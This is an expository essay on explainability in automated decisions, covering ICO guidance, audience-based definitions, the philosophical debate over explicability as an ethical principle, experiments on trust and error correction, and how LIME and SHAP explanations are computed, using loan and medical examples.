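The most detailed official attempt to list what an explanation should contain comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, part of their joint guidance, there are six types. Each has a side that concerns how an organisation designed and runs its system ("process-based") and a side that concerns one decision ("outcome-based"). At the applicant's bank, with its neural network, they might look like this:

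| Type | How the bank built and runs the system | This refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | why it chose a model this hard to interpret | which facts counted most, in plain words, and how a statistical result applies to her |
| Responsibility | who does what at each stage, including outside suppliers | how to get a human review, and how long it takes |
| Data | where the training records came from and how the bank checked them | which records about her the model used |
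| Fairness | what the bank did to find and reduce bias | whether similar applicants got the same answer |
| Safety and performance | how accurate the model is and how the bank monitors it | whether the model was working properly, and how uncertain the estimate is |
| Impact | which effects on people and society the bank considered | what the refusal means for her, and what might change it |

An organisation does not have to give everyone all six types of explanation. The choice depends on the setting, the data, the impact of the decision, its urgency and the audience, according to *ICO publishes guidance on AI decision making*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The ICO notes that an impact explanation is often best given before the decision, when people can still choose whether to take part.

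The list covers far more than a counterfactual does. The ICO describes the main aim as justifying a result to the person it affects, which goes further than naming the factors behind it. In similar material, the Alan Turing Institute adds that an adequate explanation should confirm that the outcome meets criteria set during design, an idea close to design publicity. Yet none of the six types is devoted to the reasons for the design. The ICO wants organisations to account for their choice of model, their data and their measures against bias, but a bank could give all six types of explanation without saying why it refuses people above 6% instead of 8%.

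Responsibility is the type of explanation closest to accountability, the half of AI4People's definition that the Expert Group moved elsewhere. In its 2019 consultation draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO reasoned that people who would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker should be able to expect one from those accountable for an AI system. The current version lets an organisation identify a role or team instead of a named person. It also recommends that the people handling a review include someone who carried out the original decision. That person knows the case, but an applicant may not want to appeal to the officer who refused her.

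If the bank bought its model, it should also tell her about the supplier, though this may be less useful to her than it sounds. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions does not bind anyone. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* presents it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO published the guidance in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*) and put it under review after a new data protection act became law in June 2025, according to a notice on the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guidance was still in use in October 2026, when the ICO asked for evidence on AI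 agents and listed it among the guidance it was building on (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) reports that regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code had apparently not come out by November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. Meanwhile, the ICO has consulted on separate guidance about automated decisions. In that guidance, according to Inside Privacy, it tells organisations not to confuse people with overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. If the final version keeps that advice, most people will be told little about how the systems work.

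### Explainable to someone

How technical an explanation can be depends on its audience. Chazette and colleagues included the audience in their definition of explainability, which they settled on after a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They call a system explainable in an aspect X, to an addressee A, in a context C, if and only if an explainer can give A information that enables A to understand X in C. The context includes how much time people have and how much is at stake.

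By this definition, a developer who advertises an "explainable" credit model hasn't said what about the model can be explained, or to whom. The model might be explainable to its engineers when they ask about its error rate, but not to the applicant when she asks about her 9%.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a forerunner of this definition, adds that software or a human expert must be able to produce the explanation, so one that exists only in theory is not enough.

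Researchers can also test whether people understand an explanation, for example with questionnaires. If the applicant reads the bank's letter and cannot say what counted against her, the letter has failed as an explanation, however accurate it is. But people can also understand a false explanation, so passing the test is not enough.

Chazette and colleagues adopt a division of the people involved into users, affected parties, deployers, developers and regulators. Loan officers are users, and loan applicants are affected parties. The Expert Group blurred this distinction by writing the questions in its assessment list about "users". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, found that researchers too still define explainability in terms of a generic "user" or "human" and overlook differences in what people need and can follow.

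The same person can also need different things at different times. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) therefore adds a goal to the definition and requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding. If the applicant's goal is to reapply, the €960 figure may be all she needs. If she wants to complain to the regulator, the bank's reasons for the limit and its record with people like her would help her more.

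### A patient, a doctor and a regulator

Medicine makes similar distinctions, tied to informed consent. *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (Ursin, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four levels, using radiology as its example. Disclosure means telling the patient that the hospital used an AI system. Intelligibility means explaining how such systems work in general and what risks they carry. Interpretability concerns the particular system: what data it takes in, what its developers trained it on, how accurate it is, and how much of the decision a human makes. (A hospital can provide all of this for an opaque model, so the term has a different sense here than in "interpretable model".) Explainability means being able to say why the system produced this output for this patient, so that the doctor can defend or challenge it.

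Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to examine chest scans. The network estimates a 30% chance that a 9 mm spot on a man's lung is cancer, and the hospital recommends a needle biopsy when the estimate is above 10%. The patient has to decide whether to have the biopsy, his doctor has to decide whether to advise it, and a regulator is reviewing whether hospitals should use the network.

The patient mostly needs to know about consequences and risk. He would want to know what could go wrong with the biopsy, what could happen if he waits three months, how often the model raises a false alarm, and whether a doctor has also looked at the scan. A counterfactual would help him little. He might learn that the estimate would have been below 10% if the spot had been 5 mm across, but he can't shrink the spot. In another experiment, Wachter and colleagues produced counterfactuals for a model of diabetes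 risk. One gave the insulin level at which a woman's score would have been 0.51. They did not model cause and effect, so she could not assume that changing her insulin level would make her healthier.

The doctor has more use for the factors. She suspects that the spot is an old scar. If she learns that the estimate was based mainly on the spot's size and ragged edge, and that the model never received the man's scan from five years ago showing the same spot, she has a good reason to disagree. The information the model lacked may be the most valuable part of the explanation for her. Ursin and colleagues compare this to a disagreement between peers, and in their survey of techniques, counterfactuals serve only this last level. They do not replace telling the patient how the system works or how often it fails.

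The regulator needs results from thousands of scans, not an explanation of this one. It also needs the reasons for the 10% limit and an account of what the developer and the hospital do when the model gets worse. If the results showed that the model misses 4 of every 100 cancers overall but 12 of every 100 in people with scarred lungs, the regulator could tell hospitals to stop relying on it for those patients.

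But the patient and the doctor need that figure too. If the model had given the man with the scarred lungs a reassuring 3%, he would have had more reason than anyone to ask how often it misses cancers in people like him. Sorting explanations by audience helps with wording and detail, but a hospital that reported the figure to the regulator and gave patients only the average would have left out what mattered most to him.

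None of the three so far needs to know the mechanism, but the developer's engineers do, because they can't work out what to repair just from knowing that the model misses 12 of every 100 cancers.

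## Whether explicability deserves to be an ethical principle

Medical ethics has four principles, none of them specifically about explanation, although doctors spend much of their day explaining things to patients. Anyone who wants to add explicability as a fifth principle for AI has to show that explanation matters more, or differently, when a model contributes to the decision. Floridi and colleagues made that case in 2018 in little more than a paragraph, and philosophers have argued about it since.

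### The argument from the other principles

Floridi and colleagues start by asking who uses AI and who is subject to it. In medicine, one person prescribes the treatment and another receives it. With AI, they write, "we" could be either, and a small fraction of humanity is designing systems that change life for nearly everyone else. The loan officer uses the bank's model to assess applicants, but is also subject to it if the bank tracks how often each officer departs from the model's estimate.

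They then argue that nobody can follow the four older principles without understanding the system. To make sure AI does good and avoids harm, people must be able to see what good or harm it does and how. To protect their autonomy, people must know how AI would act in their place before they let it. To be just, they must hold developers and deployers to account for bad outcomes, which requires some understanding of why those outcomes happened.

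The step about autonomy relies on the idea that people who use AI choose which decisions to hand over. Medicine rarely needs this idea, since a patient's choice is whether to accept or refuse a treatment. Under what Floridi and colleagues call a "decide-to-delegate" model, people may give up a decision for a good enough reason, such as efficacy, but must be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. A bank that lets its model decide every loan application under €5,000 has delegated in this sense, and should have known beforehand roughly how the model would treat those applicants.

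All of this is plausible, but the steps call for different kinds of knowledge. People can often measure harm without understanding its source. A hospital can count the cancers its network misses without knowing how the network classifies scans. Understanding becomes valuable when circumstances change. Suppose the government lets borrowers pause their repayments during a recession, and most who pause later repay in full. A model trained on their records might count a pause in a borrower's favour. Once the scheme ends, most people who pause are in trouble. The model would still do well in tests on the old records, but someone who could see how it worked might notice the problem before the bank lent to any of these people.

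A bank can learn how a system will act by watching it for a while. Good records may be enough to hold someone to account, if they show that an officer typed in the wrong income. So the argument strongly supports knowing a system's effects, usual behaviour and history. It gives less support to the request of the woman at the bank, who wanted a reason for her own 9%. Defenders of explicability usually support that kind of request by saying that an explanation builds trust, lets the applicant contest the decision and keeps the officer in control of it.

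### Explanations and trust

Floridi and colleagues call explicability "a critical tool to build public trust", and the Expert Group says much the same about users' trust. This is a claim about how people react, so researchers can test it.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched for computer science papers on explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024. They found 1,305 and kept the 90 that reported the statistics they needed. Across these studies, the correlation between explainability and trust was just under 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust that goes along with explainability:

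0.196² ≈ 0.038, or about 4%

This correlation is better described as weak, the term used in the results section, than as "moderate", the term used in the abstract. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain (I², the usual measure of this, was 78%), so explanations may raise trust a good deal in some settings and hardly at all in others. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which record what people say about a system rather than whether they rely on it.

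Sometimes people trust a system for reasons other than the explanation it gives. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which local people helped create a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had made it.

Even a strong correlation between explicability and trust would be an odd basis for an ethical principle, since a bank could also raise trust by sending a warmer letter. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) therefore replaces trust with warranted trust, or trust in something that deserves it. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon requires the trusted party to be competent and to treat the fact that others are counting on them as a strong reason to do what those others expect. A model can meet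 only the first condition, so the question of whether trust is warranted applies to the whole arrangement of software, staff, developers and rules.

People reasonably take pills whose workings nobody understands, because trials have shown them to be safe and effective. Cheon accepts this but thinks lending is different, because an applicant expects a fair process as well as an accurate result, and nobody can tell what an opaque model based its result on. This objection has some merit, but an audit can reveal a lot about fairness without explaining any individual decision. An explanation is one way to find out whether a bank deserves trust, and it may not be the best one.

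### Catching a model's mistakes

If explanations led to warranted trust, people who received them would follow a model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people over four experiments. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula that multiplied facts about each flat by fixed weights. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some people saw the formula and its weights. The formula used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

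People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict. This supports the step about delegation, since it suggests that a simple, visible model helps people know how it would act. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an opaque model with eight facts, although most participants would have done better to follow their model's predictions than to adjust them.

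The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, those who saw the formula also made worse estimates than those who saw only the prediction, and people with no model did best.

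Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Two results support this. In one experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In another, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were online workers pricing flats for a few dollars. An experienced loan officer might do better, but would probably have more than eight facts to look at.

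More recent experiments have used written explanations, which are closer to what a bank would send. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled people with no experience of AI 73.3% of the time. For people who had used AI before, the figure was 36.9% with text but 59.0% with bar charts. A bank that tested its explanations only on its own analysts could easily choose a format that misleads its customers.

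*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from a system that combines several kinds of data. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of participants' decisions that followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. Suppose the advice is right in 90 cases out of 100. The number of good decisions per hundred would then be:

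without explanations: 0.9 × 69.9 + 0.1 × 40.0 ≈ 66.9

with explanations: 0.9 × 74.6 + 0.1 × 37.7 ≈ 70.9

The whole gain of four more good decisions in every hundred comes from cases in which the system was already right. A bank would be pleased with that gain, but an applicant with a wrong estimate is no better off than before.

The most encouraging of these results comes from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations identified relevant passages of evidence and described how they related to the system's verdict or its certainty. Earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could lead people to false conclusions, but these explanations neither increased nor reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment with about 200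 people, reports that participants found the explanations helpful. Participants also said they used them more often when the system was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), although catching errors requires using them more when the system is wrong.

### What people need in order to overrule or contest

The loan officer has control over a decision only if the officer can do something other than agree with the model. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) takes the whole purpose of explicability to be giving people this control, which he describes as the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. He argues that people need to know the considerations that led to the particular output to have that ability. A general assurance that the system performs well is not enough. If the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient,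 the surgeon's record would not justify leaving it there.

The experiments suggest that knowing which considerations the model weighed will not, by itself, give the officer much control either. An officer who reads that missed payments counted most against the applicant will probably agree, because missed payments usually matter. It would be more useful to know how few applicants like her the bank had in its records, how often the model is wrong about such people, and what information the model lacked. The flat-pricing results suggest that officers should write down their own view of an application before they see the estimate. None of this helps if the officer has four minutes per file or has to justify every departure from the model to a manager.

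Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person using the algorithm, because he sees the purpose of explanation as control. He argues that an applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of her high debt-to-income ratio cannot tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify the refusal, but that a specialist could. Cheon agrees that the applicant may need more information to judge the decision, but replies that this is no reason to withhold the explanation from her.

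A better reply is that applicants know things specialists don't. Suppose the applicant's two missed payments were on a phone contract that somebody else took out in her name. The officer sees an acceptable consideration, correctly applied, and approves the refusal. Only the applicant can see that the refusal is wrong, and only if somebody tells her which payments were missed.

To contest the refusal, then, she needs the records that counted against her, in enough detail to recognise an error. She also needs the standard the bank applied and its reasons for that standard, in case she objects to the rule itself. And she needs to know what evidence would change the result and who can change it, while the loan would still be useful to her. Cheon tentatively suggests that users need to understand how the model works, while recipients need to know the cause of one decision or what would have changed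 it. But knowing this about one decision is not enough for an applicant who wants to dispute the rule.

### Decisions, not deciders

Robbins accepts that some decisions call for reasons, but he objects to making explicability a requirement on AI. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but when she suddenly starts to dance, he accepts a shrug. It would be silly to demand that children be "explicable", because whether they need to explain themselves depends on what they did and whether it could hurt someone. He argues that people should likewise ask which decisions require explanations, whoever or whatever makes them.

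Robbins's example of a decision that needs no explanation is card fraud detection. An algorithm flags a payment, the bank locks the card, and the customer confirms that the payment was genuine. Robbins writes that people care only whether the algorithm does better than other methods. That is mostly true, although a customer whose card the bank locks on every trip abroad might reasonably want an explanation.

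Much of this is compatible with the guidelines as written. Floridi and colleagues wrote of "socially significant decisions", and the Expert Group made the degree of explicability needed depend on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. Robbins anticipates this point and answers that once people specify which decisions need explaining, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

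But AI does require people to think about explanation earlier. A loan officer who decides alone can at least try to give reasons afterwards, whereas a bank that uses a neural network may have lost the ability to give them when it bought the model. The duty to explain decisions therefore creates an earlier duty for the people who build and buy the systems that will make them, and a principle addressed to those people is a sensible way to express it.

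Robbins draws a stricter conclusion than the guidelines did. He thinks that because refusing a loan requires an explanation, a bank should not leave that decision to opaque machine learning, but should write the acceptable considerations into ordinary software. Although he argues against explicability, his position would serve the woman at the bank better than the guidelines do, since the Expert Group never settled whether her bank could keep its neural network and offer her records and audits instead of an explanation.

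### The emergency call

Robbins also worries that a general requirement would block useful systems that pose little risk. Nobody needs AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to explain its moves. His more serious example is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. He reports that it recognised cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds faster on average. The software does not explain its alerts, so he thinks a principle of explicability would keep it out of use.

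Robbins argues that this software cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses a cardiac arrest that the operator would also have missed without it. This would be right if operators behaved the same way with the software as without it, but he concedes in a footnote that they might come to assume that nothing is wrong unless it alerts them. False alarms can also cause harm, because an ambulance sent to someone who has fainted is unavailable for a cardiac arrest.

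The two percentages compare software on its own with operators on their own. Callers depend on how well operators do with the software, which a randomised trial can measure. In 2021 Stig Blomberg and colleagues published such a trial from Copenhagen, in which a model analysed emergency calls and alerted operators to a random half of the suspected cardiac arrests it flagged. Among the confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, operators recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Although the software alone had outperformed operators alone by twenty percentage points, its alerts led to little or no improvement in what operators did.

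The trial supports Robbins's view that people should judge such a system by its results, since no explanation of a single alert could have revealed what the trial found. But it also undermines his confidence that the system was plainly worth having, and it doesn't show whether operators would have made better use of the alerts if they had known what prompted them.

### If we know the good reasons, why not write the rule?

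The objection that gives Robbins's 2019 paper its title starts from the premise that an explanation is useful only if somebody can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. If an algorithm refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, the loan officer must know that these are bad reasons. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, they can write them into a rule and do not need machine learning. Explicable AI would then be possible only where it is pointless. He compares this to the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, under which only the insane may stop flying missions but anyone who asks to stop must be sane.

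The weak point is the step from judging a reason to writing the rule. A lending committee may know that income, debts and missed payments are acceptable considerations and that height is not, without knowing whether two missed payments last spring should outweigh ten years of punctual ones. A rule needs weights as well as a list of acceptable considerations, and the purpose of training is to find those weights in past records. A dozen facts that can each be low, medium or high give 3¹² = 531,441 possible applicants. The committee could sensibly discuss any one of them but could not decide all the cases in advance.

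Robbins supplies a counterexample himself. He writes that dermatologists recognise malignant moles by looking at them and have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but find it difficult to describe what a malignant mole looks like. If so, people can have good judgement about something without being able to turn it into a rule. A dermatologist who learned that an algorithm was reacting to a ruler beside the mole would know at once that this was a bad reason, but would still be unable to write software that recognises malignant moles.

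He also considers reasons that nobody expected, such as a diagnostic algorithm relying on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not say immediately whether that was acceptable, but they could test it and, if it held up, add it to a conventional program. An explanation can therefore teach people something, but the conventional program might not be as good as the algorithm, which may have used eye colour only in combination with twenty other things.

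Robbins also overlooks the simple credit model with a dozen weights, where the bank knows beforehand which considerations are acceptable and still learns something from its data. His objection is stronger against a neural network, because the patterns it picks up may not match anything people have a name for, and an officer can hardly approve or reject a consideration that nobody can state.

### Explanations made afterwards

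*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) centres on that difficulty. The paper is about post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method estimates how much each fact contributed to an opaque model's output. Robbins accepts that these can be useful for research, where they may suggest things to test, such as an unsuspected sign of skin cancer, but he claims that they have no ethical value.

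The argument divides outputs into those that people can verify independently and those that they can't. If an algorithm classifies a mole as malignant, a biopsy can check the result. That gives the doctor and patient all the control they could want, so an explanation adds nothing. Other outputs, such as a ranking of job candidates, can't be checked this way. Even if the person hired does well, a rejected candidate may have been better. People can judge such an output only by judging the considerations behind it, so an explanation would be valuable if it were accurate.

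Robbins doubts that anyone could know whether a post-hoc explanation is accurate. He likens it to a translation from a language that nobody can read. Using one to justify a hiring decision would be like asking an outside committee to guess why the real committee chose a candidate, without speaking to its members. The explanation might list acceptable factors when the model was using some combination of them as a proxy for race.

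The biopsy is only a partial check, because doctors perform it on the moles that the algorithm flags. If the algorithm wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the patient goes home and nobody checks. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Whether people can verify an output therefore depends partly on what they do with it, and the people whose results go unchecked most need another safeguard. Robbins notes that such algorithms vary in accuracy with skin colour, which makes the lack of checks on harmless classifications more worrying.

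The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic, because explanations can be tested. A traveller who speaks no German can test a phrasebook by ordering a coffee and seeing whether one arrives. Likewise, if an explanation attributes a refusal to missed payments, the bank can remove them from the file, run the model again and see whether the estimated risk falls. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the explanation is complete, so Robbins is right that an explanation cannot rule out the use of a stand-in for race. But testing can give people grounds to suspect one, which has some ethical value. If the estimate drops by four points when the bank changes only the applicant's postcode, someone should have to explain why.

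### A principle, or a means to the other four?

Other critics think explanation matters a great deal but see no need for a fifth principle, because the existing four already cover the duties involved. Frank Ursin and two colleagues argued this after looking at what professional bodies in radiology had said about AI. In their view, doctors must explain AI to patients because informed consent requires it, and that comes under autonomy. Developers should make systems that doctors can understand because oversight prevents harm. Patients need to be able to appeal against decisions on equal terms, which is a matter of justice.

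The objection also has a more general form. An ethical principle such as "do no harm" states something worth pursuing for its own sake, whereas people need to understand a system only in order to pursue such goals. On this view, explicability is an epistemic requirement, knowledge that people need in some situations but not others to follow the real principles. If an opaque program times the traffic lights well and treats nobody unfairly, it is hard to say what would be wrong with using it. Floridi and colleagues seem to concede the point, because every step of their argument recommends explicability for the sake of something else.

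Treating explicability as a separate principle also risks counting the same losses twice. Suppose a bank compares two models, and the opaque one makes harm harder to detect, which counts against it under non-maleficence, and makes it harder for applicants to plan their finances, which counts against it under autonomy. If the bank then marks the model down for poor explicability as well, it counts those losses again.

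Defenders of the fifth principle can answer that the critics expect too much of a principle. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who set out the four principles of medical ethics in 1979, originally placed them between grand moral theories and particular cases. People who disagree about why harm is wrong can still agree to avoid it. Explicability could sit at the same level, since under almost any moral theory, it is wrong for a doctor to rely on a tool that she knows she can't understand. Its role would be to enable the other principles. Joseph DeMarco's "mutuality principle," proposed in 2005, is a partial precedent in bioethics for a principle about other principles. Under it, people should look for ways to serve all their basic values together before they sacrifice one to another.

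This answer shows that the word "principle" is broad enough to cover explicability, but not that explicability matters independently of the other four principles. A convincing example would be a case where someone is owed an explanation that none of those four requires. Such cases are hard to find. An applicant may deserve a reason for the bank's decision even if her estimate is accurate, the bank treats her like everyone else, and she agreed to the scoring. But the obvious ground is that she needs the reason to run her own life, which already falls under the principle of autonomy.

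The critics seem to be right about where the duty of explicability comes from. Whether it should have its own heading in a guideline is a more practical question, and the history supports the defenders. When the Expert Group moved accountability from explicability to fairness, the clause on explicability no longer mentioned anyone who had to answer for the system. Duties that people can derive from other duties are easy to forget, and a busy developer with a checklist is unlikely to derive them. Other fields have accepted longer lists, such as frameworks of seven principles for public health and ten for global health nursing.

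The heading also protects accountability, the half of explicability that these arguments tend to neglect. Atf and Lewis, citing Christian Herzog's work on the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability, use "explicability" as the broader term, meaning that people have the means to understand a system's results and, if necessary, challenge them. If Robbins is right about post-hoc explanations, a bank should stop relying on them to justify its refusals, but it would still have to say who is responsible for the model and who can reopen a file.

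### A duty that can give way

Cheon is less concerned with explicability's rank than with how binding it is. Cheon proposes treating it as a prima facie duty, one that people must fulfil unless a weightier consideration overrides it. For example, a person may break a promise to meet for lunch in order to take a neighbour to hospital, but not because something more amusing has come up. Beauchamp and Childress understand their own four principles in this way, so allowing exceptions would not make explicability weaker than the others.

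The duty applies only in morally significant situations, and Cheon concentrates on cases where an algorithm assesses a person's abilities, character or circumstances in ways that affect their life. This limit excludes AlphaGo and answers most of the worry about low-risk uses. Where the duty does apply, accuracy, speed, privacy or fairness might outweigh it. A hospital could justifiably prefer a more accurate diagnostic model to one it can explain, and an emergency service may have no time for explanations.

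The fairness example is less persuasive. Cheon suggests that a simple, interpretable model may rely on a fact that stands in for race or gender, so less explicability might sometimes be fairer. But people can at least see that fact in an interpretable model and remove it, whereas an opaque model could be using the same fact without anyone noticing.

Treating explicability as a duty of this kind changes what the bank has to show. Under the Expert Group's wording, the bank could say that explaining the 9% was impossible and move on to the substitutes. Under Cheon's, it would need a reason for choosing a model it could not explain, and that reason would have to outweigh what the applicant lost. Robbins would not accept any such reason, because he thinks opaque models should not be used at all for decisions that require an explanation. His position is easier to apply, but it would forbid a hospital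 from using an opaque model that saved lives if the diagnosis required an explanation.

Cheon adds a condition that would be awkward for banks: a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept or consent to it. In lending, those people include refused applicants. Somebody would have to ask them whether three fewer bad loans in every thousand are worth losing an explanation for the decision, because signing a loan application does not show that they accept that trade-off.

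## Explaining opaque scoring and classification models

To apply Cheon's test, a bank has to know how much accuracy it would gain from an opaque model and whether it could still explain the model's outputs. Researchers have studied both questions for years, mostly with models like the bank's, which take in a picture or facts about a person and return a score or a category.

### Sources of opacity

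In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies keep systems secret, most people lack the training to read them, and some models are too large and complex for anyone to follow. The applicant's bank may face all three at once. The software company guards its model as a trade secret, the loan officer couldn't interpret the model's weights even if she had them, and the engineers who can read the weights still don't know why the estimate was 9%. Beisbart (2026) suggests that "opacity" may be just an umbrella term for several such difficulties, so a company that calls its model opaque hasn't said which difficulty it means.

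A developer can choose to end secrecy about a model without publishing it, by letting a regulator inspect it or an auditor examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Explaining the model to people who lack technical expertise takes more work, but a developer can write a description that a loan officer can understand and pass on to applicants.

Some networks are opaque even to their own engineers. A developer can avoid this kind of opacity by choosing a simpler model before training. After training, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation.

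### How LIME works

The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each fact in an application a number showing how much it raised or lowered the estimate. In their general form, they only require someone to run the model, so the software company could let the bank use them without revealing the model's weights.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method relies on the fact that a short enough stretch of a curve looks almost straight. The bank's network may combine missed payments with everything else in a file in a very complicated way, but a simple formula might give nearly the same estimates for people who closely resemble the applicant.

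To find that formula, the software makes several thousand copies of her application and alters each one at random, for example by removing a missed payment or raising her income. It runs every copy through the network and records the estimate. Then it gives each copy an importance that falls with its distance from the real application:

importance = exp(−distance² ÷ width²)

Someone has to choose the width. A copy one width away counts 37% as much as an exact copy, and a copy two widths away counts about 2%. The software then looks for the formula with a handful of weights that best matches the network's estimates, with errors on the nearest copies counting most. Those weights are the explanation, and from them the bank might learn that, for people like this applicant, each missed payment adds about two points of risk.

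LIME can help developers find faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model classified about 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Accuracy tests had missed the problem because the test messages had the same headers.

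Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases in which LIME fails. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, a formula based on which patches of the picture are present cannot explain the label. If the network's estimates vary erratically even among people much like the applicant, no simple formula will fit them. The software can measure how badly the formula fits, and a bank that reports the weights should report that figure too. Because LIME generates the copies at random, a second run can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this and other uncertainties in LIME's explanations.

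### A Shapley calculation

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on how to fairly divide the proceeds of a joint effort. SHAP treats the facts in an application as the contributors, and divides among them the difference between the model's estimate for the applicant and its estimate for a reference applicant.

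Suppose a man with high debt and a short credit history applies to the bank, and the model puts his risk of default at 27%. The reference applicant, who has low debt and a long history, has a risk of 5%, so there are 22 percentage points to divide between debt and credit history. The bank runs two more applications through the model. High debt with a long history gives 15%, and low debt with a short history gives 9%.

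High debt adds 10 points on its own, and a short history adds 4. The other 8 points appear only when the two occur together, so it isn't obvious which fact they belong to. Shapley's method changes the reference applicant into the real one, one fact at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each fact adds.

| Order | Added by high debt | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| debt, then history | 15 − 5 = 10 | 27 − 15 = 12 |
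| history, then debt | 27 − 9 = 18 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| average | 14 | 8 |

The bank can now write that debt contributed 14 points and credit history 8. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other division meets a few reasonable conditions. For example, the points must add up to the whole difference, and a fact's share must not fall if a developer changes the model so that the fact matters more.

This makes the answer sound settled, but the proof applies only once someone has chosen the reference. Suppose the bank picks a reference applicant who also has high debt. That person's estimate is 15%, and the only difference from the man is credit history:

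debt: 0 points

credit history: 27 − 15 = 12 points

The same refusal now has two explanations, and neither contains a mistake. Debt is the main reason in one and plays no part in the other. The 14 and the 8 come from asking why the man looks riskier than someone with little debt and a long history, and the 12 comes from asking why he looks riskier than other people who owe a lot. Whoever chooses the reference therefore determines which reasons the explanation gives. A bank that expected complaints about its treatment of young people, who tend to have short histories, could choose a reference that puts most of the points on debt, and the man could not tell this from his letter.

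The 5% reference makes sense in this case because the man wants to know why he didn't get a loan, and it compares him with someone who would have got one. The bank would have refused the indebted reference applicant too. But the bank accepts many kinds of people, so there are still many possible references. In practice, SHAP often uses the average over a sample of past applications, and somebody has to choose the sample. A bank that gives people Shapley values should at least say whom it compared them with.

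The points are also poor advice. If the man paid off his debt, his estimate would fall from 27% to 9%, which is 18 points rather than 14. The bank would still refuse him because its limit is 6%.

Real applications contain more than two facts, and each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. Twenty facts make 1,048,576 combinations, so the software tries some of them and estimates the result. To leave a fact out, it commonly fills in values from other applicants as if the facts were unrelated. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

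### How reliable the explanations are

By 2022, many data scientists were using several explanation methods side by side and getting different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 of them at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

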